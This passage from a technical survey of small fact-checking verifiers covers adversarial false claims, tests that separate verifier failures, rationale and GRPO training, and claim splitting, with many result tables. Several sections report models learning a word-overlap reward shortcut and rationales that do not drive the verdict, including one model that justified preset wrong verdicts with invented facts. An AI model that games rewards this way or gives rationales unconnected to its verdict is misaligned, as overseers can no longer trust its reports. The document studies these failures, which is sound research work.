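- The **context** layer has three statements, each of which connects at least two observations.
- The **interpretations** are three conclusions, each of which draws on at least two context statements.

The model then changes one statement in the context or interpretation layer, leaves all the observations unchanged, and writes a claim that follows from the altered graph. In one example, a breast cancer trial admits only Japanese women with a certain tumour type and a tumour over 2 cm. The altered statement opens the trial to women of any nationality. The resulting claim gets the tumour type and size right but says that women of any ethnic background can enroll.

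One line of the source contradicts that claim, so a verifier must check the last subclaim to reject it but doesn't need to combine evidence. The instructions to GPT-5-mini forbid claims that one sentence can refute, but the formal definition allows them, and this one was included. At least some of the test therefore measures whether a verifier checks every subclaim. A tester who wants to measure only the ability to combine evidence should read the claims and exclude those that one sentence settles.

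#### Results by model

On the clinical trial reports in the NLI4CT dataset, Qwen3 32B did 20 points worse on the new false claims than on ordinary ones. The next table gives the same comparison for two other datasets, SciTab (tables in computer-science papers) and SciVer (charts in such papers). Each cell shows the share of false claims rejected, first for ordinary claims and then for the new ones.

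| Model | SciTab | SciVer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 93.0% → 91.0% | 92.5% → 87.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.5% → 89.5% | 94.8% → 83.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.0% → 82.5% | 84.5% → 73.4% |
| o4-mini | 88.0% → 77.0% | 87.8% → 63.4% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 89.0% → 74.0% | 87.3% → 60.6% |

Every model did worse on the new claims, and charts caused the largest drops. Gemini 3.0 Flash lost 26.7 points on SciVer, although it scored close to o4-mini there on ordinary false claims. The SciVer results have little bearing on small fact verifiers because most of them read only text.

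Decoding settings strongly affected the smallest model's results. With random sampling switched off, Qwen3 0.6B rejected 86.5% of ordinary false claims on SciTab but only 27% of the new ones. At a temperature of 1.0, the gap disappeared. Liu and colleagues attribute this to random sampling sometimes producing correct rejections by accident, which would make a high temperature a poor setting for this test. They also suggest that the small model leans towards acceptance when sampling is off, but its high rejection rate on ordinary false claims doesn't fit that explanation well. Whatever the cause, reports of a small verifier's results on these claims should state the temperature.

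Longer wording doesn't explain the drop. When Liu and colleagues rewrote 50 ordinary false claims from each dataset in a longer, more formal style, the models rejected them about as often as before. The labels are a weaker part of the study. One author checked all 685 new claims while looking at the graph and the altered statement, and kept 583. Someone who already knows where the error is may find a claim more clearly false than a fresh reader would. If some of the claims are ambiguous, the models' acceptances are partly defensible.

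#### Four evidence conditions

A model might accept these claims because it never finds the facts that refute them, or because it finds those facts but draws no conclusion from them. To separate the two explanations, Liu and colleagues gave eight models the source and the claim, with different amounts of information from the unaltered graph.

| Help from the graph | Effect on rejection of the new false claims |
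|---|---|
| none | baseline |
| observations | no consistent gain: flat on trial reports, slightly up on tables, down on charts |
| observations and context statements | moderate gains |
| the whole graph | near-perfect on trial reports and tables, back to the baseline on charts |

Listing the relevant facts hardly helped, so finding them was probably not the main obstacle. Pavlíček and colleagues' results on ordinary claims also suggest this, since most of the errors they traced occurred when the model had the complete evidence in its input. Liu and colleagues tried different prompts, but these only made the model more or less cautious.

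The gains from the rest of the graph are harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues conclude that models have the facts but can't draw the conclusion from them. But the context and interpretation layers include the original statement that GPT-5-mini altered. In the trial example, that statement restricts eligibility to Japanese women, which directly contradicts the claim, so a model that receives it only has to compare two sentences. The experiment therefore shows that models can reject these claims when the conflict is explicit, but it is less clear that they were failing to combine evidence before they received these layers. In this example, the list of observations also contains the restriction, so a model that still accepted the claim would have overlooked a stated fact.

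### Telling the three failures apart

Changing the document while keeping the claim and its label fixed can show which of the three failures caused an error. In the Lund clinic document, the first sentence gives the number of patients on the drug, forty, and the second gives the number who had a severe attack, twelve. "Most patients in the drug group had no severe attack" is therefore true, and "Most patients in the drug group had a severe attack" is false.

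The key version of the document gives both numbers in one sentence but leaves out the conclusion: "Within a year, twelve of the forty asthma patients in the drug group had a severe attack." Another version adds the conclusion. The verdicts on the true claim should follow these patterns.

| Document | Verifier that can't combine sentences | Over-cautious verifier |
|---|---|---|
| numbers in two sentences | rejects | rejects |
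| numbers in one sentence | accepts | rejects |
| conclusion stated | accepts | accepts |

A verifier that rejects the claim even when the document states the conclusion has another problem, such as a badly set threshold. A verifier that fails only on the middle version may be weak at arithmetic rather than over-cautious, so the test set should include claims whose conclusions involve no numbers.

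For the false claim, the document with both numbers in one sentence is again useful, but the tester also rewords the claim.

| Change | Verifier that can't combine sentences | Verifier that relies on shared wording |
|---|---|---|
| numbers in one sentence, same claim | now rejects | still accepts |
| same document, claim in different words | still accepts | now rejects |

The comparison works only if putting the numbers in one sentence leaves the claim's word overlap with the document unchanged. It does here, since eight of the false claim's nine word pairs occur in both versions of the document. If neither change affects the verdict, the verifier may accept too much in general, or it may be unable to infer that twelve is less than half of forty. Testing it on a document that states that most patients had no severe attack would distinguish these explanations.

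Counts from the whole test set are more reliable than single cases. Suppose a verifier rejects 60 of 200 true claims that need evidence from two sentences. When the facts are put in one sentence, it accepts 35 of the 60, and when the document also states the conclusion, it accepts another 15. That would suggest 35 aggregation failures, 15 cases of over-caution or weak inference, and 10 errors with some other cause. The tester must also run the single-sentence version on the 140 claims that the verifier accepted at first. If 5 of those now fail, the net gain is 30 claims, or 15 percentage points, and McNemar's test gives $(35-5)/\sqrt{40} \approx 4.7$, far more than chance would be likely to produce.

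The distance between the two facts is worth testing separately because, according to *MiniCheck*, the datasets in LLM-AggreFact do not require combining evidence that is far apart. The tester inserts neutral sentences between the facts and records the acceptance rate at, say, 0, 100, 300 and 600 words. A gradual decline suggests that the model itself is the cause. A sudden drop near the verifier's chunk size means that the facts have landed in different chunks, so the model never receives them together.

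## Training a verifier to write out its reasons

A verifier that writes down the relevant facts before its verdict should be less likely to accept a claim just because its wording matches the source, or to miss a second sentence needed to judge it. The evidence is mixed. Rao and colleagues found that writing rationales raised the balanced accuracy of ThinknCheck, their one-billion-parameter verifier, by 20.6 points. Seo and colleagues found that an eight-billion-parameter verifier did equally well with or without rationales.

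### Building ThinknCheck

Rao and colleagues trained on the same 24,100 explanations that Rao and Callison-Burch examined for reasoning patterns. GPT-4o-mini wrote them for the development portion of LLM-AggreFact, and the researchers kept only those whose verdict matched the human label. They read 100 of the explanations and found them accurate.

They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a general model, storing each of its weights in four bits to save memory. They used LoRA, which leaves those weights unchanged and trains only small added matrices. The model learned to reproduce the rationale and then a YES or NO. They held back a fifth of the data and trained for one pass on the rest, about 19,300 examples. A second copy was trained on the same data with the same settings, but to write only the verdict.

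| Model | Output | Balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, no fine-tuning | verdict | 55.7 |
| Gemma 3 1B, no fine-tuning, prompted to reason | reasoning, then verdict | 51.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B, trained on verdicts only | verdict | 57.5 |
| ThinknCheck | rationale, then verdict | 78.1 |
| MiniCheck 7B | verdict | 77.4 |

Prompting alone made the small model worse, although Rao and colleagues tried only one such prompt.

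ThinknCheck's 0.7-point lead over MiniCheck 7B is weak evidence that rationales help, because the two models trained on different data. MiniCheck 7B trained on 14,000 examples from ANLI, a collection of difficult entailment pairs, and 21,000 synthetic ones. ThinknCheck trained on the development portion of the benchmark it was tested on, so it could learn the style and labelling conventions of each source dataset. This may also be how it overtook GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the rationales ThinknCheck trained on but scores only 74.0 in the comparison by Bergeron and colleagues. The filter kept only rationales that led to the human label, so ThinknCheck never trained on those where GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the annotators.

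A fair comparison would train both models on the same examples, or test them on a dataset that neither had seen. SciFact could have served as the unseen dataset, but MiniCheck 7B's score of 50.0 on it is doubtful.

ThinknCheck's score is high. *GauntletScore* (2026), a fact-checking system that its developers compared with the public leaderboard in November 2026, averages 79.5 over the eleven datasets. MiniCheck 7B's 77.4 is also an average over datasets. Rao and colleagues give the formula for balanced accuracy but don't say whether they averaged over datasets or pooled all claims, which can change the score by several points.

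### Why the verdict-only model did so badly

The 20.6-point gain, from 57.5 to 78.1, may be overstated because the starting score is suspiciously low. AlignScore, with 355 million parameters, and MiniCheck, with 770 million, were also trained only to give verdicts, and they scored 70.4 and 74.7 on the ten original datasets. A one-billion-parameter model should be able to do about as well without rationales.

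One possible explanation is the balance of labels. If most training claims were supported, a model that learned only the last word could do well in training by nearly always answering YES. A verifier that accepted 95% of supported claims and rejected only 20% of unsupported ones would score 57.5. Rao and colleagues do not report these two rates.

Random sampling is another possible explanation. The researchers ran their models at a temperature of 1.0, so a model that gives YES a probability of 0.7 still answers NO about three times in ten. This hurts a verdict-only model more if reasoning raises the probability that models give their preferred answer. *Veri-R1* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025) trained three-billion-parameter verifiers that reason and search for evidence before they answer. After doing so, these models gave most of their verdicts a probability close to 1.

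A tester can easily check both explanations by reading off the probabilities of YES and NO from the verdict-only model, choosing a threshold on held-out claims, and scoring the model again without sampling. If the score rises to about 70, most of the apparent gain from rationales came from how the comparison was set up.

### Short and long rationales

Rao and colleagues also asked how much reasoning is best. They sorted the test claims by the number of tokens in ThinknCheck's rationale and split them into ten equal bins of about 2,900 claims. Balanced accuracy was highest in the middle bins. Recall was higher than precision in the bins with short rationales but lower in those with the longest.

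Recall is the share of supported claims that the verifier accepted, and precision is the share of accepted claims that are supported. Recall exceeds precision exactly when false acceptances outnumber false rejections. Short rationales therefore went with more false acceptances than false rejections, and very long ones with the reverse. That makes sense if the verifier ends a short rationale at the first matching phrase, while writing a long one gives it more chances to find something missing.

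But the comparison uses raw counts, so it also depends on the labels in each bin. Suppose a verifier accepts 80% of supported claims and rejects 80% of unsupported ones, whatever the length of its rationale.

| Supported claims in a bin of 1,000 | False acceptances | False rejections | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 140 | 60 | 80% | 63% |
| 900 | 20 | 180 | 80% | 97% |

The pattern reverses even though the verifier behaves the same way in both bins. Rao and colleagues do not report the mix of labels in each bin, so the link between length and direction of error is less certain than the balanced accuracy curve.

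Neither result shows that length causes errors. As the researchers point out, harder claims tend to need longer rationales, so the longest bins probably contain the hardest claims. A tester can control for this by comparing rationales for the same claim. Sampling produces a different rationale each time, so the verifier can judge each claim ten times and the tester can compare the five shorter rationales with the five longer ones. If the longer ones still end in more false rejections, the claim's difficulty can't be the reason.

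### Training with a reward

Supervised training shows a model good rationales to copy. Reinforcement learning lets the model write its own and rewards the ones that lead to the right verdict. Rao and colleagues tried this with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several replies to the same document and claim, in this case five. Random sampling makes them differ.
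2. A fixed rule gives each reply a reward.
3. The program compares each reward with the average for its group.
4. An update makes replies with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. A limit on the size of the change keeps training stable.

In the standard version, step 3 also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward of reply *i*, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $A_i$ sets the direction and strength of the update.

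The reward had two parts:

$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{accuracy}}$$

The format part is +1 if the reply contains a marked rationale and a marked verdict, and −1 otherwise. The accuracy part is four times a class weight, positive for a correct verdict and negative for a wrong one. The weight is 0.6356 for supported claims and 2.3435 for unsupported ones, so the accuracy part is about ±2.5 for a supported claim and ±9.4 for an unsupported one.

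Suppose two replies reject an unsupported claim and three accept it, all in the right format. Each rejection gets a reward of 9.9 and each acceptance gets −8.9, so the average is −1.4. The update then makes the two rejections more likely.

Reward training did not help. It lowered the base model's score from 55.7 to 52.6. A model that had already learned from rationales scored 74.2 after reward training, below ThinknCheck's 78.1. The researchers read the outputs and found that the model had drifted towards answering YES whenever a claim reused the document's phrases.

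The second comparison does not show whether reward training helped or hurt, because the paper does not give the score of the checkpoint that training started from. That checkpoint is labelled "SFT-400", which probably means 400 steps of supervised training. At 16 examples a step, that is 6,400 examples, about a third of the full course. Rao and colleagues present the result as a negative finding for one short configuration and suggest that other rewards or longer training might change it.

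### What the class weights imply

The two weights reveal how many training claims were supported. A common way to balance two labels is to give each the weight

$$w = \frac{N}{2n}$$

where *N* is the number of examples and *n* the number with that label. The share of examples with the label is then $n/N = 1/(2w)$.

| Label | Weight | Implied share | Claims out of 24,100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| supported | 0.6356 | 78.7% | about 18,960 |
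| unsupported | 2.3435 | 21.3% | about 5,140 |

The shares add up to 100%, which would be unlikely if the researchers had chosen the weights another way. About 79% of the training claims were therefore supported, and a model that always answered YES would be right about them equally often. The paper mentions no class weights for the supervised runs, so a lean towards YES is a plausible reason for the verdict-only model's score of 57.5.

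In reward training, the weights should cancel this advantage. If TPR and FPR are the shares of supported and unsupported claims that the verifier accepts, the average accuracy reward is

$$0.787 \cdot 4 \cdot 0.6356\,(2\,\text{TPR}-1) + 0.213 \cdot 4 \cdot 2.3435\,(1-2\,\text{FPR}) = 4\,(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})$$

A verifier that always answers YES gets an average reward of 0. One that accepts every claim with high overlap and rejects the rest does better if those claims are true more often than others. With the overlap rates from the earlier example, 60% for supported and 30% for unsupported claims, this shortcut averages 1.2 out of a possible 4. The reward depends only on the verdict, not on how the model reached it, so a weak model can increase its reward by learning the shortcut.

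GRPO also has trouble correcting the shortcut once a model has learned it. If all five replies accept a false claim, they get the same reward, so none is above average and the update does not favour any of them. If the model rejects such a claim in 2% of its replies, only about 10% of groups of five will contain a rejection.

It is also possible that the weights had no effect. All five replies in a group concern the same claim and label, so they share one weight, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. In the example with two rejections and three acceptances, $A_i$ is 1.22 for a rejection and −0.82 for an acceptance, whatever the weight. Rao and colleagues used Dr. GRPO, a variant that drops the division, but it is unclear from the paper whether the software had it switched off. If the division stayed on, supported claims outweighed unsupported ones four to one in training, and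 that alone would push the model towards acceptance.

### Reward training in larger verifiers

Reward training has worked better for models with three to eight billion parameters. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on filtered explanations from DeepSeek-V3.2 and then with GRPO. They measured macro F1 on HoVer and on LLM-AggreFact claims with Seo and colleagues' corrected labels.

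| Training | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| none | 56.3 |
| verdicts only, 52,000 examples | 79.1 |
| supervised rationales, no reward training | 82.6 |
| reward training, no supervised rationales | 83.4 |
| both | 86.4 |

Reward training without any supervised start raised the score by 27 points, whereas Rao and colleagues' model lost 3 points. Model size is one likely reason for the difference, since GRPO can only reinforce good replies that the model already writes sometimes. The scores of 82.6 and 86.4 differ in data as well as method, because the reward stage used two additional datasets of claims that need several facts. The same recipe raised Qwen2.5 3B from 73.3 to 83.4, but nobody has published a comparable success with a one-billion-parameter model.

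FaithLens also gets a point for its explanation if a second model, Llama 3.1 8B without further training, gives the right verdict after reading the document, the claim and the explanation. Removing this reward lowered macro F1 only to 85.7, but GPT-4.1's average rating of the explanations fell from 90.4 to 84.7. An explanation that only states the right verdict could also get the point, so the reward doesn't guarantee sound reasons.

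He et al. addressed the shortcut more directly by tying the reward to the evidence a verifier cites. For claims that the evidence supports or refutes, a correct verdict earns the full label reward only if the verifier cites all the annotated evidence, half if it cites more than half, and nothing otherwise. This is meant to stop a model from answering "support" after checking a single subclaim. Without the rule, the Qwen model's rate of citing all the evidence fell sharply after about 60 training steps. The rule exempts claims labelled "not enough info", so a verifier that fails to find the evidence has the best chance of a reward if it gives that answer, which could make it over-cautious.

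The gains in *Veri-R1* varied by dataset. Qwen2.5 3B's label accuracy rose from 42.7% to 61.1% on EX-FEVER, which was in the training data, but only from 62.3% to 63.7% on HoVer, which was not. Training it on GPT-4o's written reasoning instead left its accuracy on EX-FEVER unchanged and lowered its accuracy on HoVer to 60.9%. These verifiers search for their own evidence, so some of the improvement comes from better searching.

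Simple rewards are still common in 2026. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) rewards its detector only for whether its verdict is correct, and another model writes the false claims it judges. *From Detection to Diagnosis* adds a reward for locating the error. *SOPO* (2026) includes a four-billion-parameter baseline trained with ordinary GRPO, which caught 91.0% of flawed texts written from structured data but only 59.8% of flawed summaries. A verifier that relied on shared wording would miss flawed summaries, but a comparison at equal word overlap would be needed to show that this was the cause.

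### Rationales against direct answers

Seo and colleagues' verifier, ClearCheck, allows a cleaner comparison because the same model can give its verdict with or without reasoning first. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on both kinds of reply to every claim and averaged the two losses. The table gives macro F1 on the claims with corrected labels.

| Model | Reasoning first | Verdict only |
|---|---|---|
| ClearCheck, 8B | 83.8 | 83.8 |
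| Same design, InternLM2.5 7B | 81.9 | 82.8 |
| 8B trained on ANLI alone | 81.7 | 81.1 |
| 8B trained on ClearCheck's data, verdicts only | – | 80.9 |

Writing out its reasoning made little difference to ClearCheck's scores, even on claims that need several facts. It scored 84.3 with reasoning and 83.9 without on HoVer, and 67.9 with and 69.0 without on CoverBench. The model in the last row, which never learned from rationales, scored 2.9 points lower, so rationales may help during training even if the finished verifier doesn't write them. This gap is about three times the standard error of a single score, but it comes from one training run of each kind.

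Bergeron and colleagues report a larger effect for their four-billion-parameter HalluGuard. Its balanced accuracy was 75.7 with reasoning and 67.6 when a prompt switch turned reasoning off. But HalluGuard was trained only on replies with reasoning, so the drop shows that it depends on the reasoning it learned to write. A separate copy trained to answer directly might have done much better than 67.6.

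The measured gain from reasoning also depends on how researchers obtain the direct answers used for comparison. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) found that many models reason in writing even when told not to. For the most accurate of 36 models, reasoning gained 2.7 points compared with the answers it gave when asked to reply directly, but 16.0 points compared with answers that the researchers began for it and cut short after a few words. Tests of general models as verifiers should therefore report whether the "direct" replies contained reasoning. The problem is unlikely to affect ThinknCheck's verdict-only copy, which had learned to write one word.

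The reported gains from rationales shrink as verifiers grow, from 20.6 points at one billion parameters to 8.1 at four billion and none at eight billion. Small models might need to write out their reasoning, while larger ones can reach the verdict without it. But the baselines at the two smaller sizes are weak, so the trend could also reflect how carefully each team trained its direct verifier.

### Does the verdict depend on the rationale?

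A rationale could let a person check the verdict even if it doesn't improve accuracy, provided that the stated reasons led to the verdict. ThinknCheck reached a correct verdict on the boiling point of water although its rationale contained a false conversion, which suggests that the stated reasons sometimes don't lead to the verdict.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured this by cutting the reasoning short and making the model answer at once. If $p_k$ is the probability of the final answer after the first *k* tokens and $p_T$ the probability after all *T* of them, the causal importance of the reasoning is

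$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. A CIR near 0 means the model's answer was already determined before it began to reason.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B on 40 puzzle and algorithm tasks, rewarding only the final answer. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks, and on 18 it ended below 0.1. On tasks where the reasoning mattered little, a model trained to answer directly improved about as much. On eight such tasks, supervised training on 64 expert explanations before the reward stage raised causal importance from about 0.05 to 0.4. Adding a reward for causal importance also raised it, without reducing accuracy. These results suggest that a verifier first trained on supervised rationales is more likely to use its rationales than one trained on verdict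 rewards alone. But the tasks did not include fact verification, and the researchers preferred tasks with more than two possible answers.

*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) tested fact verification with LLaDA, a diffusion language model that can fill in the words of a reply in any order. The verdict usually settled within the first few steps, before most of the justification existed. When the researchers set a wrong verdict in advance, the model justified it with faulty logic in 37% of cases and with invented facts in another 13%. Yet when they gave it corrupted justifications, its accuracy dropped to 57.3%. So the model could settle on a verdict early and still change it in response to the justification. Ordinary verifiers, which write from left to right, may behave differently.

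A verifier with a good benchmark score still needs such tests. *RFEval* (2026) inserted reasoning that argued for a wrong answer and checked whether models followed it consistently. Across models and tasks, the correlation between accuracy and this kind of faithfulness was 0.09, indistinguishable from zero. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) trained a model's internal states to agree with an outside checker. They could then read the checker's result from those states, but the model's written rationales were not reliably faithful.

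A tester can adapt these methods to a small verifier with two runs on the same claims. The first run cuts each rationale at the start, the middle and the end, and records the verdict each time. The second replaces the rationale with one written for the opposite verdict. If the verdict without any rationale matches the final one on 380 of 400 claims, and the opposite rationale changes only 30 verdicts, the rationales have little influence. A person who reads them is then checking explanations that the verdicts mostly didn't depend on. Rao and colleagues have not reported either test for ThinknCheck.

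## Changing the training data, splitting claims or using a larger model

Developers can also repair a verifier by changing its training examples, splitting each claim into parts, or using a larger model or several models at once. These changes target different failures, and each can make another failure worse even if the overall score rises.

### Training examples that need several facts

*MiniCheck* reports the largest effect of training data. Its synthetic examples, many of which require two sentences to support one fact, raised the 770-million-parameter verifier's score by 14.8 points at a fixed threshold and by 6 points after tuning.

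The developers made half of the synthetic examples by writing documents for existing claims and half by writing claims about existing news articles. Leaving out the first half lowered the score by 2.0 points and leaving out the second lowered it by 3.2, so either half alone gives most of the benefit. Each half has only 7,000 examples, but the same underlying model scored just 61.4 after training on 163,000 ordinary entailment pairs, so more data alone doesn't have the same effect.

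Seo and colleagues extended the idea to claims that draw on several documents. Their eight-billion-parameter verifier, ClearCheck, trained on 57,000 pairs from ANLI and 25,200 synthetic claims. Llama 3.1 405B wrote the synthetic claims through a procedure called extract-ask-answer:

1. **Extract** a fact from a Wikipedia article. The article on computers, for example, contains the fact that computers can execute programs.
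2. **Ask** a question about the fact, such as what a computer program is.
3. **Answer** it from another article, which a search tool finds.
4. Repeat these steps to build a list of facts, each with its source articles, and write a claim from the list.
5. Make unsupported versions by removing some of the articles or changing a detail in the claim.

Seo and colleagues trained a copy on the ANLI pairs alone to isolate the effect. The table gives macro F1 on the claims with corrected labels.

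| Source of the claims | Claims | ANLI only | With multi-hop data | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoverBench | 238 | 58.5 | 66.0 | 7.5 |
| HoVer | 281 | 75.6 | 81.0 | 5.4 |
| SciFact | 89 | 86.5 | 87.5 | 1.0 |
| LLM-AggreFact | 982 | 80.8 | 81.1 | 0.3 |

The gains are mostly in the two sets that need several facts. Over the whole test, F1 rose by about two points for each label, and both copies accepted about 68% of the ambiguous claims, so the gains don't look like a simple shift towards accepting or rejecting more claims.

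The evidence is weaker than the size of the gains suggests. Sampling error on the difference between two scores is around 4 points for sets of this size, though less when both models judge the same claims. Seo and colleagues trained each version once, and the better one had 44% more training data. Without a third version trained on 25,200 extra ordinary examples, it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from multi-hop claims and how much from more data. HoVer's claims come from Wikipedia, as the synthetic ones do, so CoverBench is better evidence that the skill transfers.

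### Training claims built from graphs

Lei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FactCG*, started from a mismatch between training claims and real ones. They had GPT-4o turn each document into a graph whose links are short statements relating two people, places or things, then counted the connected links behind each supported claim. A single link supported 71% of MiniCheck's synthetic claims about news articles. In RAGTruth, whose claims come from language models in use, the share was 43% for summaries and 51% for answers to questions. A sentence can contain two links, so counting links overstates how often a verifier must combine sentences.

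Their method works in reverse, picking a chain of three or four links from a document's graph and having GPT-4o write a claim that mentions everything on the chain. To make the claim unsupported, GPT-4o deletes one link from the document. The label depends only on whether a link was deleted, so no model has to judge whether the document supports the claim. This saves money and avoids a judge's mistakes, but it also omits the check that mattered most in MiniCheck's procedure, where more than half of the documents still supported the claim after a sentence was removed.

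Lei and colleagues made about 2,100 examples this way and another 14,600 from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two collections of questions that require information from several paragraphs. They added these to MiniCheck's training data. The table shows the average balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact, with thresholds tuned for each dataset, and the points lost when they removed the new data.

| Underlying model | FactCG | Without graph-based claims from documents | Without claims from question sets | Without either |
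|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa large | 75.4 | −0.7 | −0.7 | −1.9 |
| DeBERTa large | 77.2 | −0.5 | −0.1 | −3.1 |
| Flan-T5 large | 76.7 | −1.1 | −0.9 | −1.3 |

These effects are smaller than MiniCheck's 6 points, partly because MiniCheck's synthetic examples remain in every version. The effects also depend heavily on one dataset, AggreFact-CNN. Removing all the new data lowered the DeBERTa version's score on it by 10.1 points, which accounts for almost a third of that version's average loss. AggreFact-CNN has only 57 unsupported claims, and many of their labels are doubtful.

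The same paper has a better test of whether the data taught verifiers to combine evidence. Lei and colleagues took supported claims from WiCE that need at least two evidence sentences and deleted one of those sentences from the document. They report how often a verifier accepted the claim with the full document and rejected it after the deletion, both as a share of all these claims and as a share of those it accepted with the full document. Dividing the first share by the second gives the acceptance rate with the full document, shown in the third column.

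| Underlying model | Verifier | Accepts with the full document | Of those, rejects after the deletion | Right both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | MiniCheck | 71% | 34% | 24% |
| RoBERTa | FactCG | 45% | 54% | 24% |
| DeBERTa | MiniCheck | 70% | 38% | 27% |
| DeBERTa | FactCG | 76% | 45% | 34% |
| Flan-T5 | MiniCheck | 78% | 37% | 29% |
| Flan-T5 | FactCG | 71% | 46% | 32% |

Only the DeBERTa version of FactCG improved on all three measures. The RoBERTa version seems the most cautious when evidence is missing, but it rejects more than half of the true claims even with the full document. It gives the right answer both with the full document and with evidence missing no more often than MiniCheck does. When a sentence the claims depended on was removed, the best verifier in the table still accepted 55% of the claims it had accepted with the full document.

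### Examples from the target domain

Rao and colleagues added 614 examples from SciFact and 398 from their set of mathematical claims, all with rationales, to the 24,100 examples originally used to train their one-billion-parameter verifier. The new version, ThinknCheck-Science, scored higher on all three tests.

| Test | ThinknCheck | ThinknCheck-Science | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-AggreFact, balanced accuracy | 78.1 | 79.2 | 1.1 |
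| SciFact, balanced accuracy | 64.7 | 66.4 | 1.7 |
| Mathematical claims, accuracy | 52.2 | 61.0 | 8.8 |

The SciFact gain is smaller than the standard error of a single score on 300 claims, about 2.8 points. Over-cautiousness was the most common error on SciFact, but Rao and colleagues do not report how many true claims the new version rejects, so it is unclear what the new examples fixed.

The gain on mathematical claims is far larger than sampling noise would produce, but it may come from testing the model on claims it was trained on. The 398 training examples came from the same 2,634 claims that form the test, and the paper doesn't say whether the researchers removed them from the test. If all of them stayed in and the model had memorized them, its accuracy would rise to about 59% with no improvement on the rest. That is an upper limit, because the model probably wouldn't memorize every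 claim in one pass of training. Removing them might not be enough, because each problem yields one true and one false claim about the same document, and a model trained on the true claim could use the answer it learned to recognize the false one. A safe split puts both claims about a problem in the same set.

Training on about 1,000 examples from other domains did no visible harm on LLM-AggreFact. Anyone repeating this should check each type of error separately, since the average can stay the same while false rejections fall and false acceptances rise.

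### Splitting claims into subclaims

Splitting claims seems a natural way to apply the closed-world rule. A language model breaks the claim into subclaims, the verifier checks each one, and the claim passes only if they all pass. *MiniCheck* tested this on its ten datasets, where most claims split into two to four subclaims. The table shows balanced accuracy before and after splitting.

| Verifier | Average | AggreFact-CNN | WiCE |
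|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.3 → 75.6 | 66.7 → 70.1 | 80.4 → 77.6 |
| AlignScore | 70.4 → 71.5 | 52.4 → 65.6 | 66.0 → 63.9 |
| SummaC, simple variant | 67.9 → 69.1 | 51.1 → 62.4 | 62.8 → 64.8 |
| MiniCheck, 770 million parameters | 74.7 → 73.3 | 69.9 → 65.9 | 72.2 → 72.9 |
| SummaC, trained variant | 62.1 → 58.8 | 65.2 → 65.2 | 54.3 → 50.9 |

For AlignScore and the simple version of SummaC, nearly all the gain from splitting claims comes from one of the ten datasets, AggreFact-CNN. Claims in that dataset are summaries several sentences long, and AlignScore accepted 93% of the unsupported ones when it read them whole. Splitting also multiplies the verifier's work by two to four, and it raised the cost of using GPT-4 from $107 to $212.

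The mixed results follow from simple arithmetic. If a verifier accepts each true subclaim with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it accepts a true claim with *k* subclaims with probability

$$P(\text{accept}) = p^k$$

| Subclaims | Each accepted 95% of the time | Each accepted 98% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 98% |
| 2 | 90% | 96% |
| 3 | 86% | 94% |
| 4 | 81% | 92% |

If a claim is accepted only when all its subclaims are, and errors are independent, a verifier that wrongly rejects one true subclaim in twenty will reject almost one true four-part claim in five. Errors are rarely independent, because a confusing document can cause several at once. Whatever the pattern of errors, this verifier will accept between 80% and 95% of true four-part claims.

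If one of the four subclaims is false and the verifier accepts it 30% of the time, the whole claim passes with probability 0.30 × 0.95³, or 26%. With splitting, the verifier therefore accepts 81% of true claims and 26% of false ones, a balanced accuracy of about 78%. If it had accepted 95% of true claims and 60% of false ones when reading claims whole, splitting would raise its balanced accuracy by about 10 points. If it had accepted 90% and 25%, splitting would lower it by about 5. Splitting helps a verifier that overlooks details in long claims and hurts one that already checks them, which fits the contrast between AlignScore and MiniCheck.

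Splitting a claim can also remove the error that the verifier should find. Liu and colleagues built false claims from supported facts, and these claims are wrong only in how they connect the facts. If the splitter lists the facts but drops the connection, every subclaim passes.

#### Splitting along a graph

Some claims can't be checked in independent parts because one part identifies what another is about. Jeon and Lee's example is the claim that a musician from the group Tall Birds plays percussion in a band formed in Issaquah, Washington. The claim names neither the musician nor the band. In their method, GraphCheck, GPT-4o rewrites the claim as statements with placeholders for anything unnamed. FLAN-T5-XL, the three-billion-parameter verifier, fills in each placeholder from retrieved articles and then checks each statement.

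The order matters because "Issaquah" is a better search term than "Tall Birds", which may return pages about birds. GraphCheck therefore tries up to five orders and accepts the claim if every statement passes in any single order. This helps keep rejections from compounding. The table compares macro F1 on HoVer for the verifier alone and with GraphCheck.

| Hops | Annotated articles included: alone | With GraphCheck | Search results only: alone | With GraphCheck |
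|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77.6 | 78.5 | 73.2 | 73.4 |
| 3 | 66.8 | 68.9 | 61.3 | 63.5 |
| 4 | 63.2 | 66.6 | 59.7 | 55.8 |

When the verifier is given the right articles, splitting claims helps more as the number of hops grows. When it has only search results, splitting lowers the score by almost 4 points on four-hop claims, because one missing article can leave a placeholder wrong and lead to a wrong verdict on the whole claim. On EX-FEVER, whose claims follow the documents' wording closely, the verifier did better without splitting in every condition.

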